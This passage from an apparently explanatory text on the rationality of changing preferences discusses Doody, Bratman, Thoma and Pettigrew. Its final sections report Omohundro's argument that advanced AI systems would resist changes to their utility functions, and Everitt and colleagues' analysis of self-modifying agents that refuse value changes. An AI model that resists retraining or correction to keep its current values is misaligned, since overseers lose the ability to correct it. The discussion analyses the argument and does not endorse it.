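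In the first case, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. A contestant who slightly prefers the beach puts a $50 voucher in box B. Moments later she decides she would rather ski, so she takes box A and loses the voucher. In the second case, the contestant prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise, and a die roll has given the ranch a five-sixths chance of being in box B. She puts the voucher there, learns that the ranch is in box A, and takes box A.

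Both contestants made a reasonable bet and lost $50, but only the first seems to have done something irrational. She was betting on her own future preferences, which made sense if she thought she had at most a 50% chance of changing her mind.

Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about themselves. We depend on cooperation, and people don't want to work with someone who is unpredictable or keeps losing bets. The first contestant could have hidden her change of mind by taking box B. The second could not hide her bad luck, because the audience knew the odds and saw where the prizes were. On this account, the first contestant neglected a desire she had when she chose, so she violated a synchronic norm.

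Doody also considers an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student leaves his sick mother to fight the Nazis, completes his training, then changes his mind and goes home. He would have done better to stay with her from the start, and he too could have hidden his change of mind by carrying on. But we are inclined to forgive him. Doody suggests this is because much more is at stake than a flattering story, because months have passed, and because the decision may change what kind of person he is and whose opinion he cares about. Moss's alternative explanation is that we object most to changes of mind that are quick, unreflective, repeated or strategic, when we may suspect that the person has not really changed her mind.

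Doody admits that the evolutionary part of this account is speculative, and leaves open whether there are diachronic norms. But the account shows that our reaction to the first contestant is weak evidence for such norms. It also gives her a reason only to act as if she had not changed her mind, which she can do by taking the beach holiday while still thinking that skiing would be more fun.

### Stable plans

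The philosopher Michael Bratman gives a more practical reason to value stability. People have too little time and attention to think through every decision when it arises, so they settle some matters in advance and work out the details later. Once the traveller has decided on Cardiff, she can book time off and arrange to meet a friend there. If she reconsidered the trip every morning, neither she nor her friend could rely on her plans.

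This is a strong argument for fairly stable *intentions*, but intentions can be stable when preferences are not. The traveller might have no preference between Cardiff and Amsterdam but intend to go to Cardiff because she had to pick one. Or she might come to like Amsterdam slightly better and keep her plan because changing it would be more trouble than it is worth. Her friend needs her to turn up in Cardiff, whatever she prefers. Stable preferences make it easier to keep a plan, but so does a promise or a habit of not reopening settled questions.

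Bratman (2012) proposes a norm that really is diachronic. Roughly, it is irrational to abandon an intention if you have been confident throughout that your grounds adequately support it. This would apply to someone who thinks he has good enough reasons both to join the army and to stay at home, and who keeps switching between the two. But the norm allows the traveller to change her plan if her reversal means that she no longer thinks her grounds support going to Cardiff. It also allows the conservationist to change hers once she has thought of the native plants.

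Even the stability of intentions may not need a diachronic norm. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, describes John Broome's view that intentions settle what we do over time because of rational requirements that apply at each moment. For example, as long as a traveller intends to go to Cardiff, she is under pressure to intend whatever she believes is necessary for getting there. This gives her a reason every morning to get on with the arrangements, whether or not she remembers intending to go the day before.

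### Can present preferences support past ones?

Perhaps the traveller's present preferences give her a duty to respect her earlier ones. Many decision theorists think that a rational agent takes the best means to her ends, and that her preferences over outcomes are the standard for judging whether she has done so. Thoma calls this view *preference-based instrumental rationality*.

This standard gives the traveller no reason on Tuesday to keep her Cardiff ticket, because she does better by Tuesday's ranking if she exchanges it. Keeping it is better only by Monday's ranking, and using that ranking to judge her Tuesday choice assumes that past preferences have authority over present choices, which is the claim we wanted to support.

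Thoma prefers to judge actions by an agent's more basic desires for particular features of outcomes. These desires may permit more than one ranking. Suppose the traveller wants sea air and good museums, but her desires don't determine how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Ranking Cardiff first could then be as reasonable as ranking Amsterdam first, and she could switch between the two rankings without making a mistake or changing her basic desires.

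Thoma thinks the standard requirements of decision theory bind only people who want stable dispositions to choose. If the traveller still wants stability on Tuesday, she has some reason to stick to Monday's ranking. But she would not have that reason if she had lost her wish for stability overnight, along with her taste for Cardiff.

One could appeal instead to her preferences about which preferences to have. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that these higher-order preferences often change at the same time as ordinary ones. A person without children may be glad that she cares most about her friends, then become a parent and be just as glad that she cares most about her child. Pettigrew also asks why we should change our ordinary preferences to fit our higher-order ones and not the other way round.

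### Averaging over past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew proposes treating a person's past, present and future selves as a group making decisions together. He argues that whichever self is deciding should use a weighted average of all their utilities.

His main example is someone deciding whether to adopt a child. At present she would rather keep her time for her friends and an evening club she helps run, but she knows she would value being a parent more if she became one. Suppose the utilities are as follows, where the last column shows how she would value each choice after making it.

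| | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Don't adopt | 6 | 8 | 7 |

If she gives weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to her past, present and future selves, adopting is worth 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.4 and not adopting is worth 7.3, so she should not adopt. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, adopting is worth 7.4 and not adopting 7.2, so she should.

The averages make sense only if all the selves' utilities are on the same scale, and we saw that representation theorems do not provide one. If we double the unit for the future self's utilities, they become 5 and 3.5. Under the second set of weights, adopting is then worth 4.4 and not adopting 5.1, so the recommendation reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed.

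Under Pettigrew's proposal, she chooses by averaging the values she has at different times, but the proposal doesn't restrict what those values can be. If she adopts a child, the averaging rule allows her to come to value parenthood at 10 or to go on valuing it at 4.

The same is true of the traveller with a week booked in each city. On each day, accepting the dealer's offer is worth €9 more to her by that day's ranking and €11 less by the other day's. Suppose a euro matters equally to her on both days, and she gives the current day's ranking a weight of *w* and the other day's ranking 1 − *w*. She should accept only if

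9*w* > 11(1 − *w*),

which means that *w* must be more than 0.55. If she weights the two days equally, she refuses both offers and keeps her €2. Her ranking of the cities still reverses overnight, but the dealer can no longer profit from it.

Averaging gives past preferences some influence without letting them settle the choice. Pettigrew objects to resolute choice because it could bind you for life to a plan you made when you were young, and he doubts that the "dead hand of the past" should have that much control. But giving past selves any weight makes what you ought to choose depend on what you used to want, and a strict time-slice theorist would reject that too. After you revise your world model, your past self may also have no utility for the outcomes you now face, just as the conservationist's earlier self had no view about "cactus gone, native plants eaten".

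### Protecting one's preferences

An agent may have good reason to prevent its preferences from changing, whatever rationality requires once they have changed. Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that most advanced AI systems would try to preserve their utility functions. In his example, an agent that loves books faces a change that would make it enjoy burning them. Its future self would destroy the books it now wants to keep, so the change would be a disaster by its present utility function.

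The argument applies to people too. If the traveller foresees on Monday that her ranking will reverse, and every ticket on sale is exchangeable, she keeps her Amsterdam ticket, which is worth 0 to her that day. If she could prevent the reversal, she would buy the Cardiff ticket for €1 and keep it, which is worth 9 to her after subtracting the price. She should therefore be willing to pay up to €9 to prevent the reversal.

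Omohundro allows for exceptions. An agent might accept a change to its utility function if storing the whole function would take too many resources, or if it has preferences about the function itself. It might also want others to see that its values have changed. For example, an agent that really values revenge may be better at deterring attacks.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the argument holds for artificial agents that can rewrite their own programs. It compares three ways such an agent might evaluate a modification. To illustrate, suppose the traveller values a week in Cardiff at 10 and a week at home at 0. Taking a pill would raise the value she places on a week at home to 100, so she would stay at home.

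| Type of agent | How it evaluates the future | Taking the pill | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the utility function it will have later | 100 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, without foreseeing that it will choose differently | 10 | 10 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, foreseeing that it will choose differently | 0 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent takes the pill. The ignorant agent is indifferent and might take it by accident. Only the realistic agent refuses. Everitt and colleagues prove that realistic agents make no modifications that are harmful by their present utility functions, assuming that the agent plans perfectly and that its utility function assigns no value to being modified or unmodified.

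People often fail to meet these conditions. Someone who follows Pettigrew's advice gives some weight to the values she will have later, so she has less reason to resist a change in them. A prospective parent who thinks having a child will teach her what matters may even welcome the change.

When the conditions do hold, we can predict that an agent will resist having its preferences changed, but this does not make the changed preferences irrational. Once Omohundro's agent has come to love burning books, its new utility function gives it just as good a reason to resist being changed back, so we cannot use the argument to decide which utility function the agent ought to have. If the traveller could have prevented her reversal for €1 and didn't, she made a mistake on Monday, by Monday's ranking, but it doesn't follow that there is anything wrong with what she prefers on Tuesday.

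The agents that Everitt and colleagues study also never revise their world models. Their utility functions cover every possible history of actions and observations, so they have already valued any outcome they come across. An agent that adopts new concepts has to translate its old utility function into those concepts before it can protect that function. For example, the robot with the lamp in a sealed box could be committed to keeping its goal and still not know whether to press the button.
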